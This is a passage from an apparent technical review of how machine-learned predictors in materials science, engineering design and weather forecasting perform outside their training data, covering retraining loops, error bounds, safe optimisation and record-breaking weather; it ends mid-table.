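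The representation must also suit the quantity being predicted. Closeness in shape, for example, was a poor guide to drag error in the car comparison by Nerrise and colleagues.

### Elements as unrelated tokens

LLM-Prop did worst in most of the tests that left out an element, although it was more accurate than both tree models on randomly held-out materials from the Materials Project. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model receives "Mg" as a token, a unit of text with no built-in relation to "Ca", and may not learn anything useful about a token missing from its training texts. Consistent with this explanation, LLM-Prop did much better on crystal symmetries that were missing from its training data.

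LLM-Prop differs from the other models in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the input. *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks* (Zhao and Li, 2026) comes closer because it keeps ALIGNN the same and changes only the description of the elements. Kangming Li also led the earlier study. The table gives the average error in eV per atom on compounds of the missing element. In the first column of results, all elements have the same code, so the network receives only the geometry of the crystal. The last column shows the worst result among inputs that describe how elements are related, such as atomic number or a list of physical properties.

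| Element left out | No element information | One-hot codes | Worst input that relates elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Iodine | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Boron | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Hydrogen | 2.64 | 2.76 | 1.88 |
| Oxygen | 0.92 | 2.83 | 0.75 |
| Fluorine (with chlorine and bromine) | 1.05 | 2.83 | 1.20 |

One-hot codes did worse than no information about the elements in five of the six tests, which supports the second view's claim that transfer depends on the representation. But no input was best for every element, and hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine were hard with all of them. More chemical detail did not always help. The list of continuous physical properties worked well for iodine but gave the 1.88 for hydrogen.

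### When more data makes predictions worse

In experiments by Li and colleagues, more training data steadily reduced the error on structures inside the training domain, but helped little or did harm outside it. They trained ALIGNN on growing numbers of OQMD structures without hydrogen and tested it on structures with hydrogen. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 1,000,000 structures, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, even though the error on ordinary held-out materials kept falling. Increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 Materials Project structures without fluorine also made predictions for fluorine compounds worse.

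Longer training had a similar effect. When XGBoost was trained on JARVIS without fluorine compounds, its error on those compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose continuously. Meanwhile, its error on familiar materials kept falling, so a developer who watched only that error would keep training.

ALIGNN's errors on hydrogen compounds were also centred near zero when it was trained on 1% of the hydrogen-free structures, but with more data it systematically predicted energies that were too high. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training domain and leave its root cause open. Part of the explanation may be that a network trained on little data learns only rough rules, which cause smaller errors on hydrogen compounds than precise rules learned from other elements.

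Their analysis of the errors suggests why hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine are hard. They trained a second model to correct the first and examined which inputs the corrections depended on. For these three elements, unlike for chlorine, the corrections depended mainly on a compound's composition and much less on its structure. The relation between chemistry and energy appears to be different for these elements, so a network may be unable to learn it from the rest of the periodic table.

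### Errors in the same direction

All five models predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and fluorine compounds. For oxygen compounds, the three neural networks also tended to overestimate, while the tree models overestimated low energies and underestimated high ones. Averaging models that err in the same direction would not remove the error, and their agreement would be poor evidence that they are right.

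Similar one-sided errors occur in larger models. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural predictor of the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that potentials trained on very broad data systematically predict an energy surface that is too soft outside their domain, meaning the predicted energy changes too little when atoms move.

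Agreement between models can still be informative on familiar chemistry. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) looked for alloys on which eight potentials agreed closely with one another but differed strongly from AFLOW, a DFT database that was not in any of their training data. A second DFT database was able to resolve 3,794 of these cases, and it agreed with the potentials in 3,151 and with AFLOW in 643. All the potentials were wrong in those 643 cases, and 68% of the alloys involved contained a heavy refractory metal such as platinum or iridium. Models trained on the same data also made more similar errors than models trained on different data.

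A consistent bias does less harm if the predictions still rank the compounds correctly. ALIGNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies for oxygen compounds and 0.7 for hydrogen compounds. Li and colleagues suggested that a simple linear correction could deal with such biases, but Zhao and Li later found that it removes only part of the error. A linear correction fitted to ten hydrogen structures reduced the average error on other hydrogen compounds from 1.62 to 0.59 eV per atom. Retraining the network with the same ten structures reduced it to 0.14.

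### The dispute over five-element structures

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe GNoME, a set of graph networks from Google DeepMind that found many new candidate materials through repeated retraining. They report that the networks accurately predicted structures with five or more elements, although the training data included structures with at most four. They call this an emergent ability, meaning one that a model has only once it is large enough or has enough training data.

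Li and colleagues accept that such predictions are accurate but dispute that the ability is emergent. When they left all structures with five or more elements out of training, 92% of these still lay inside the training domain by the density measure. The error on them was lower than on randomly held-out materials, and it fell smoothly as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that usually defines emergence. Li and other researchers had earlier found that simple boosted trees could do the same. This test therefore favours interpolation. It does not address the improvement with scale that Merchant and colleagues' networks showed on crystals from a random search, which they also call "emergent".

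Geometry helps explain why structures with more elements can be easy to predict. An alloy of equal parts of four metals can be written as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This is the average of (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), which are two-metal alloys, so in composition the four-metal alloy lies inside the convex hull of the two-metal ones. One-hot element codes, which GNoME used, do little harm here because every element occurs in the training data.

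Soyemi, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Between the Lines*, tested this with a potential for twelve metals. They trained it only on pure metals and two-metal alloys, then applied it to every combination of four. Its average error was 0.06 eV per atom, about seven times its error on held-out structures of the kinds it was trained on. A second version, also trained on three-metal alloys, had the same average error, but the first made more large errors, mainly on alloys with vanadium. They then added pure gold, but no gold alloys, to the second version's training data. It ranked the gold alloys very well (R² 0.99) but predicted energies 0.16 eV per atom too high on average.

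This kind of interpolation is very useful because no one could compute examples of every combination of elements. Among 94 elements there are 4,371 pairs but about 55 million sets of five.

New combinations of familiar parts can still be hard to predict. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) tested potentials on small carbon-chain molecules whose parts all occurred in the training molecules. Most models handled longer chains. But when models trained on alcohols and aldehydes were tested on carboxylic acids, whose acid group combines the characteristic groups of the other two, errors in the forces were often more than ten times higher than on familiar molecules. The errors were concentrated on the acid group, and the models predicted the carbon chain well. An oxygen atom in the acid group has different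 surroundings from one in an alcohol, so the training molecules did not really contain the same parts.

In another pair of tests, accuracy depended heavily on which combinations of chemical groups the training data contained. Models trained on molecules with an acid group at each end and molecules with an amine group at each end did relatively well on molecules with one of each. Models trained on molecules with a single acid group did much worse on molecules with two. For MACE, one of the best models, the error in energy was about a thousand times higher on these than on molecules like those it was trained on.

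The energy of a chain is roughly the sum of contributions from its links and its two ends. A molecule with one acid end and one amine end then has the average energy of the matching molecules with two acid ends and two amine ends, so predicting it is interpolation. But if every training molecule has one acid end and one plain end, the training energies determine only the sum of the two ends' contributions. They don't determine the acid end's contribution alone, which is needed to predict the energy of a molecule with two acid ends. This could explain much of the energy error, but probably not the force error, which was also almost ten times higher for MACE.

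### Whether large pretrained models change the picture

Large pretrained models are trained on so much of chemistry that fewer cases are new to them. Hart and Pursley tested fourteen potentials on 1.45 million structures, mostly alloys, from AFLOW. For each potential, about half or more of the alloys were absent from its training data. Potentials trained mainly on OMat24, a database of 118 million structures, had average errors of 0.016 to 0.029 eV per atom on structures in their training data, and only 0.005 to 0.012 higher on new ones. For potentials trained only on smaller databases, the increase was 0.033 to 0.078. Most of the new structures had a composition found in the training data, so these results mainly concern interpolation. They suggest that a large training set widens the domain, but they don't show how the potentials would perform outside it.

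The variety of the data seems to matter more than the amount. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) tested a model for electro-optic materials, whose optical properties change in an electric field, as its database grew. When a single compound dominated the database, the model beat a simple baseline on one of four unseen materials. With the latest version of the database, it did so on 69% of unseen materials. Its success tracked the number of distinct materials rather than the number of records, although this was not a controlled experiment.

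Pretraining did not solve the problem of recombining parts. Nourollah and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained potentials on each task's molecules and found that they were not consistently better than networks trained from scratch. For one pretrained potential that they examined closely, fine-tuning reduced errors on the training molecules but barely changed errors on the test molecules.

When whole groups of elements are missing from the training data, the design of the network makes a large difference. *UniHam* (2026) compared two networks that predict a material's Hamiltonian, a table of numbers from which its electronic properties can be calculated. Removing element groups raised the error of one network 1.9 to 4.1 times and that of the other 6 to 8 times. Both networks performed well on structures several times larger than any in training, presumably because larger structures contain the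 same local arrangements of atoms. But in 1,375 out-of-distribution tests on materials, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, found that no model was consistently best and that older ones such as ALIGNN remained competitive.

The most direct evidence on representations comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the representations of 59 scientific models. On familiar kinds of material, the more accurate models had more similar representations, which suggests that they had learned some of the same physics. The researchers then tested models trained on materials with large, complex molecules that were very different from their training data. Nearly all the models predicted poorly, and their representations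 lacked much of the information needed to describe the molecules.

Models with the same training data had the most similar representations of the familiar materials, while models with the same design had the most similar representations of the unfamiliar molecules. This supports the sceptical view for cases that are truly far from the data, since a network's design appears to shape its behaviour there more than its training examples do. This influence of design may also be one reason different models make similar errors.

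A few relevant examples can bring such cases inside the domain. Zhao and Li returned small numbers of structures with the missing element to the training set and tested on the rest. Two structures cut the error for hydrogen and for the fluorine group by more than 75%. With ten, the error was below 0.2 eV per atom in all six tests, and for hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine these ten gave 85% to 95% of the improvement that a thousand gave. By contrast, adding hundreds of thousands of structures without hydrogen had made predictions for hydrogen compounds worse. But the ten structures were drawn at random from the same collection as the test structures, so they probably represented that collection better than the first few cases an engineer checks would represent an unfamiliar region.

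## The view that retraining on checked cases extends the reliable region

Defenders of validated retraining base their view on results like the large improvement from ten hydrogen structures. They hold that engineers can keep enlarging the region where a network is reliable by checking well-chosen cases at the region's edge and retraining on the answers.

### The loop, step by step

As an algorithm, the loop runs as follows:

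1. Train a model on the cases whose answers are known.
2. Propose new cases just beyond the training domain.
3. Choose which of them to check, since checks are expensive.
4. Obtain the right answers from the checker.
5. Add the checked cases to the training data and retrain.
6. Test the new model on fresh cases that played no part in the training or the choosing.
7. Stop if the errors are small enough for the intended use. Otherwise, propose new cases again.

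Materials scientists call such a loop active learning and use it mainly to train interatomic potentials. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies. In the basic version it describes, the loop can stop once the model's uncertainty estimate is low enough, so the model may never be tested on fresh cases.

The current model usually helps to propose the cases. Researchers use a potential to simulate moving atoms and look for arrangements unlike those in the training data, but ordinary simulations can miss rare events. In acetylacetone, a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. An ordinary simulation at 350 kelvin produced no jumps, while one biased towards arrangements where an ensemble's predictions differed produced 90 in half a nanosecond. In engineering design, an optimiser proposes the cases, and some optimisers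 keep each step close to designs that a solver has already checked.

A useful proposal is far enough from the training data to improve the model, but not so far that it might make no physical sense. One method for potentials computes an extrapolation grade, roughly the factor by which a new arrangement of atoms would enlarge the volume that the training arrangements span. A grade above 1 indicates extrapolation. In one study, raising the grade that triggered a check from 1 to 11 cut the number of checks from 3,712 to 397. The typical error in the forces barely changed, but the largest error rose.

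Many retraining loops pick the candidates with the greatest estimated uncertainty, which helps only if that uncertainty tracks the real error. Farthest-point sampling instead fills gaps in the data by repeatedly picking the candidate whose nearest chosen case is farthest away. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, proved a bound on the largest expected error that grows linearly with the largest distance between a candidate and its nearest training case. Compared with random choice, farthest-point sampling greatly reduced the largest error in their experiments but did not always reduce the average error. The largest error matters more to an engineer who will build a single design.

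Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the previous model. Continuing takes less computation, but the model may lose accuracy on earlier cases, as GeoTransolver did in the car experiments. To guard against this, one group that Chepkasov and colleagues cite kept 30,000 of the original configurations in the training data.

The final test needs fresh cases because a retraining loop deliberately picks unusual ones, and errors on those are a poor guide to errors in ordinary use. Even an ordinary test can miss important failures. In another study from the review, potentials had very small test errors on 112 materials but got rare events qualitatively wrong in about 9% of the materials. After about 300 further DFT calculations chosen to address these failures, the potentials got the rare events right.

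Advocates mainly argue that retraining on checked cases is efficient. Nobody can list in advance every situation that a simulation or a design search will run into, but a loop of checking and retraining finds those situations as they arise and uses its checks on them. A potential for silver iodide, for example, needed only 39 DFT calculations, and larger simulations with it then reproduced the temperature at which silver ions begin to move freely. The loop also partly answers the sceptical view, because the information about a new case comes from the checker rather than from how the network is built.

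Chepkasov and colleagues find that active-learning loops often cut the number of reference calculations tenfold. They take this as evidence that the loops are efficient on the task tested, but not that the resulting data are complete or that the model will work elsewhere. They also cite a case in which random selection beat active learning, apparently because the loop had picked extreme or distorted arrangements irrelevant to the task.

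### A moving boundary and a growing reach

Advocates sometimes fail to distinguish the claim that each round extends the training domain from the claim that the model also becomes accurate further beyond that domain, so that later rounds can take larger steps. Suppose a surrogate is trained on cars between 4 and 5 metres long, and its drag predictions stay within 5% of the truth up to 5.1 metres. Engineers then check cars up to 5.5 metres and retrain. If the surrogate is now accurate up to 5.6 metres, the training domain has grown, but the model is still accurate only 0.1 metres beyond it. Accuracy up to 6 metres would increase that distance to 0.5 metres and support the second claim as well.

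The experiments with returned hydrogen structures support the claim about the boundary but not the one about reach. Reach shrank for hydrogen compounds when Li and colleagues added more structures without hydrogen to the training data. Nobody had chosen those structures for their closeness to hydrogen compounds, so a retraining loop that selects for closeness might do better.

Engineers can test whether a predictor's reach is growing by measuring its error at a fixed distance beyond the boundary after each round of retraining. A falling error can mislead, because some regions are easier to predict than others. In the experiments of Frieden and colleagues, for example, a loop that moved towards the stiffer robot arms would have seemed to gain reach even if the predictor had not improved.

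In control engineering, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that learning a model of a system and expanding the zone in which it can safely operate depend on each other. A better model can justify a larger zone, which yields data for improving the model further. This makes it plausible that retraining can extend the reliable region, but how far depends on what each check establishes about the cases around it.

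### What one check certifies

Let f be the true function, g the model and x₀ a checked case, and let x be a new case at distance d from x₀. The error at x can differ from the error at x₀ only because the truth or the model changes between them:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)|.

The middle term is the checked error e. If truth and model together change by at most L per unit of distance, the other two terms add up to at most L × d. The error at x is then at most e + Ld, and it stays within a tolerance t as long as d is no more than

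r = (t − e) / L.

Suppose we scale each parameter so that its range has length 1. With a tolerance of 5%, a checked error of 1% and an L of 40% per unit, r is 0.1, so the check certifies every case within a tenth of the range of the checked case.

This formula does not include the number of checks. More checks certify more cases, but the certified distance around each checked case grows only if e or L falls. Reducing the checked error to zero would raise r only from 0.1 to 0.125. L cannot fall below the rate at which the true value changes, whichever model is used.

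A finer version of the bound makes the claim about reach more plausible. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) defines L as the greatest rate at which the error f − g changes. This L can be small even where the truth changes quickly, as long as the model changes with it. If retraining lowered L to 10% per unit, r would rise to 0.4. So a model's reach grows if it learns the right trend beyond its data, but the sceptical view doubts that a fitted network can do this.

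Knuth and colleagues used the bound to plan movements of a quadrotor drone and a robot arm with learned models. They trusted each model only inside a domain made of balls around its training points, and left out points where its error was unusually large. A planner that used the same models without the error bound could become unsafe. To estimate L, they sampled many pairs of points, recorded the steepest change in error, and used extreme value theory to find a value that the true L exceeds only with a small, chosen probability. This probability is correct only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

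The estimate also holds only in the domain that supplied the samples, and Knuth and colleagues note that L can be larger outside it. Engineers therefore need checks outside that domain to measure L there. If they instead assume that L stays the same, they are still extrapolating, but from a rate of change rather than a prediction. No finite L is correct where a car's drag jumps.

A certificate also applies to only one model. Retraining changes g at the old checked cases and between them, so both e and L can change. The checker's answers remain valid, and comparing the new model with them takes almost no effort. But the new model may vary more sharply between those cases, so even if its error at them is low, engineers have to estimate L again, which may require new checks.

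### The cost of dimension

With r = 0.1, each check covers 0.1 on either side, so five evenly spaced checks cover the full range of one parameter. Two parameters need a grid of 5 × 5 checks, and d parameters need 5^d. If engineers widen every range by 20%, they need six checks per parameter instead of five.

| Parameters | Checks for the original ranges | Checks for ranges 20% wider | Additional checks |
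|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 36 | 11 |
| 3 | 125 | 216 | 91 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 46,656 | 31,031 |

With six parameters, a modest widening takes about twice as many checks as covering the original domain. This count treats a case as close to a check if every parameter is within 0.1 of the checked value. If L instead limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, each check certifies a ball, which in six dimensions fills only 8% of the cube around it, so the original domain needs at least 190,000 checks.

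For the 26 shape parameters of DrivAerNet++, the grid would have about 10¹⁸ points, yet a few thousand simulations were enough for high R² scores on held-out cars. The grid is so much larger partly because it guarantees a tolerance for every possible car, whereas R² measures average accuracy. The count is also for the worst case, in which the error grows at the maximum rate in every direction from every checked case.

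Smoothness reduces the number of checks needed, because if a model has the right value and slope at a checked case, its error grows only with the square of the distance from that case. Cutting the tolerated error to a quarter then requires half the spacing between checks instead of a quarter of it. With six parameters, this multiplies the number of checks by 64, compared with 4,096 without smoothness. Rocha and colleagues give the same scaling for a ReLU network, which needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) linear pieces to bring its error below ε in d dimensions. The number still grows exponentially with dimension.

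The relevant dimension may also be smaller than the number of parameters, because real cases often vary in only a few independent ways. A proof in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses the fact that the expected distance from a new case to the nearest of N samples shrinks as N^(−1/d), where d is this intrinsic dimension. Halving the distance takes 4 times as many samples if d is 2 and 64 times as many if d is 6. A low intrinsic dimension therefore improves coverage measured by distance, but it did not improve coverage by the convex hull in the experiments of Balestriero and colleagues.

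Even when designs vary in many ways, the predicted quantity may depend on only a few combinations of parameters. Grey and Constantine (2017), in *Active Subspaces of Airfoil Shape Parameterizations*, looked for such combinations in wing sections with 10 or 11 shape parameters at speeds near that of sound. They calculated

C = ∫ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ ρ(x) dx,

where ∇f(x) lists how fast lift or drag changes with each parameter, and ρ(x) gives more weight to designs of greater interest. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the combinations with the greatest effect. Two combinations were enough to approximate lift and drag. At the spacing above, two dimensions need 25 checks, and ten need almost 10 million.

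These combinations don't provide a certificate, because the other combinations have a small effect only on average and could matter for a particular design. Finding these combinations also takes solver runs. They depend on ρ, so they may change when a loop moves to a new kind of design, which is when engineers most want to rely on them.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*, similarly reconstructed drag and lift from a few combined variables, but their variables described the computed flow, which an engineer has only after running the solver. *Multi-fidelity data fusion through parameter space reduction with applications to automotive engineering* (2021) used design parameters instead and reports that assuming a low dimension can make surrogates more accurate. Its tests included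 a car aerodynamics problem.

Known structure can reduce the count further. In the grid above, handling a variable with a reliable formula divides the number of checks by five. The reduction is much larger if the parameters don't interact. If the true value and the model's prediction are both sums of separate contributions from the six parameters, the model's error is too, and 25 checks (one base design and four changes to each parameter) determine it at all 15,625 grid points. Real designs are rarely this simple, but parameters that interact weakly need far fewer checks than the worst case.

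### Completing a model and expanding it

These counts apply only if the model receives every variable that matters. If one is missing, checking more cases does not help. Suppose the surrogate that predicts drag force from a car's shape alone is trained on simulations, half run at 38.9 metres per second and half at 30. It can give only one answer per shape. If it learns the average, it will be about 20% too low at the higher speed and 34% too high at the lower one, however many shapes the engineers check.

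In *ALETHEIA*, Croft (2026) makes this objection in particle physics. The program ALETHEIA learns how possible new interactions between particles would change the results of certain collisions. Each interaction has an adjustable strength, and the program chooses the strengths at which to simulate. According to Croft, such choices complete a model by determining the effects of the interactions it already contains, but they cannot expand it, because a rule for choosing simulations does not identify which interaction to add next.

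The reply is that leftover errors can reveal what the model is missing. ALETHEIA collects the part of each result that the current model cannot represent and looks for the dominant pattern among these parts. In Croft's test, adding the first such pattern to the model reduced the main measure of leftover structure from 5.36 to 0.17, and four additions reduced it to 0.03. When the program then introduced a second group of interactions, the model already represented their effects well enough. Physical theory determined the order of the groups, since it predicts which interactions should have the largest effects.

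This shows that the method can work under favourable conditions. Croft used exact formulas as the checker, and did not show that choosing the simulations was better than picking them at random. The missing patterns depended on quantities the model already received, namely the mass and angle of a pair of particles. Air speed in the car example is harder to recover because it is not among the inputs. The engineers would soon see that speed explains the errors if they recorded it for each simulation. But if every simulation had run at 38.9 metres per second, the surrogate could fit them all perfectly, leaving no errors to show that speed matters.

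Checking cases and retraining on them can reveal a missing variable only if that variable differs between checks, and it is much easier to identify if someone recorded it. Engineers can deliberately vary conditions such as air speed, mesh and turbulence model, but they have to know or guess which ones might matter.

### Guarantees from safe optimisation

Some loops of checking and retraining have mathematical proofs behind them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the maximum of an unknown function f without trying any case where f is below a safety threshold h. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could hurt a patient. SafeOpt's model is a Gaussian process rather than a neural network. This statistical model gives a mean and a standard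 deviation for every case x, which are used to calculate a lower limit ℓ(x) and an upper limit u(x) for the true value.

SafeOpt starts from a few cases known to be safe. It certifies a new case x′ if some certified case x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two cases and L the greatest rate at which f can change. If the lower limit at x is 0.04 above the threshold and L is 0.4, SafeOpt certifies cases within 0.1 of x. This is the same calculation as r = (t − e)/L, with a margin of safety in place of a margin of error. The algorithm then tries the most uncertain certified case among those that could enlarge the certified set or be the maximum, updates the model and repeats.

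Sui and colleagues proved that, with a chosen high probability, SafeOpt tries only safe cases and eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes at least one safe starting case, a known L, bounded noise and a known bound on a norm that measures how complex f is.

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region, and Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same information could certify that region. Its steps also shrink as f approaches the threshold, so a larger certified set does not necessarily let it take longer steps. The gap is less of a problem for engineers who use a solver as the checker, because simulating a terrible car wastes only computing time. They can jump to a distant design, check it and continue from there.

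The assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that implementations of SafeOpt use a convenient constant, such as 2 or 3, in place of the factor that sets the width of the uncertainty limits, so the guarantee no longer holds. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with the constant 2, and 2,862 runs tried an unsafe case. They also argue that users can rarely derive the norm bound from prior knowledge, and developed a version that needs only L for safety. L itself has to come from prior knowledge, because estimating it from data would require trying cases before knowing whether they are safe.

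Later work relaxes some requirements. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the norm instead of L, but its guarantee still covers only the safely reachable set. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) shows that, given a known L, sampling near the boundary of the certified set is enough to explore everything reachable. This saves many samples when there are few parameters, but fewer when there are many, because most of the volume then lies near the boundary.

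### Guarantees from imitation learning

Another guarantee concerns models whose predictions affect which cases they encounter next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn a task by copying an expert, such as steering a car in a racing game. If such a program errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. T is squared because one mistake can take the car to a part of the road that the expert never visited, where the program may keep making mistakes. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows a mistake at every step.

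In their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the program drives, the expert gives the right action for every situation the program reaches, and the program is retrained on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained programs has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single program on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1 and the numbers above, uTε is 1 instead of 1,000. If even the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

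The proof requires an expert who can label any situation and a strongly convex training objective, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. Neural networks generally do not meet the second condition. The result is also useful only if some program of the chosen type does well on all the collected data. A car surrogate that never receives the air speed would fail this requirement.

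DAgger's guarantee covers only the situations that the trained program reaches, and only on average. An analogous guarantee for car design would cover the surrogate's average error on the designs that the optimiser proposes using the surrogate's predictions. It would not cover a car that a designer draws by hand, or ensure that the surrogate is right about the one design that the company builds.

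## Record-breaking weather as a test of prediction beyond past data

Record-breaking weather occurs every year, and forecasters learn the actual outcome within days, so it is a good test of whether neural predictors work beyond their training data. The best-known results suggest that they fail, but two studies from October 2026 attribute much of the failure to how researchers trained and scored the models.

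An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state a short time later, typically six hours. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their main rival is the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. That system produces HRES, its most detailed single forecast, and IFS-ENS, an ensemble of 50 forecasts for the same time from slightly different starting conditions.

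### Errors that grow with the size of the record

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. In 2020, the weather broke these records in 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands.

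The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather on land, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018 and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

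Researchers can test this more directly by removing extreme events from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did so with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers removed every moment when air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics from one training set, which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-step scale. They removed the same number of moments at random from a control set but kept the strong storms. They then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

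The models trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. The models trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in this reduced training set, they predicted that it would weaken. These models predicted everyday weather and storm paths as well as the others did, and nothing in their forecasts signalled the error. All versions had the same design and training method, so only the missing storms can explain the difference. This is strong evidence for the sceptical view, but it covers one model and one kind of event.

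### Why a forecast of the average falls short

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, which means that they predict a single value for each place and time. Training usually penalises the squared error of that value. If Y is the outcome and c the forecast, the expected penalty is

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²,

which is smallest when c is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the weather will bring either 30 °C or 40 °C with equal probability, depending on details that nobody can know days ahead. A forecast of 35 °C has an expected squared error of 25, but a forecast of 40 °C has one of 50. Training therefore favours 35 °C. If the old record is 38 °C, the model does not predict a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A deterministic model can therefore predict too few records without being unable to produce record values.

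Judging only events that turned out extreme adds a further effect, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the departure from normal weather is the sum of a predictable part S and an unpredictable part N. The two are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The ideal mean forecast is then S. Among all cases in which the outcome was y, its average is

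E[S | S + N = y] = y × Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N)) = y/2.

So when an event turned out 3 units above normal, the ideal mean forecast was 1.5 on average, and the unpredictable part supplied the other 1.5. For an outcome of 4 units, the average shortfall is 2. The error grows in proportion to how extreme the event was, even though the forecast has no cap and is right on average over all cases. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond the record* that if we keep only outcomes above a threshold, even an ideal mean forecast is too low on average, and raising the threshold never makes this shortfall smaller.

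The same selection also affects HRES. An ideal single run of a physics-based model has a random part unrelated to that of the real weather, so it too would average 1.5 when the outcome is 3. Selection by outcome can explain why errors grow with the margin of a record, but it does not by itself explain why the errors of HRES grew less. It also favours any model that predicts extremes too often, because it ignores false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also scored the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

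Another approach measures how much information a forecast contains about extremes, even if its values are too mild. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each deterministic forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what had actually happened when the model gave higher or lower values. This conversion does not penalize a model for being consistently too mild. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. But the researchers fitted and scored the conversion on the same data, so the result shows what forecasters might extract from these models, and they would need to confirm it on later records.

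### Probabilistic forecasts of the records of 2022

Probabilistic AI models avoid the averaging by generating many possible futures. In the example above, about half of their forecasts should be near 40 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four such models, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, against IFS-ENS. The test covered land outside Antarctica in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days, and took the old records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021. They measured a new record's depth, the margin by which it passed the old one, in standard deviations of that month's local extreme from year to year. Where the July maximum has a standard deviation of 2 °C, a depth of 2 means 4 °C above the old record.

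Their main score compares the forecast probabilities with the outcome above a threshold u, such as the old record:

∫ᵤ^∞ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or lower, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the actual value x is z or lower and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and a model predicts 41 °C with certainty. Its score is 2 if the temperature reaches 43 °C, and 1 if the temperature stays below 40 °C. Every case is scored, whether or not a record fell, so a model does not improve its score by exaggerating extremes.

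The table shows how much lower the AI models scored than IFS-ENS, from the least to the most successful of the four.

| | Two days ahead, at the old record | Two days ahead, at a depth of 2 | Ten days ahead, at the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 2–10% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 9–17% |

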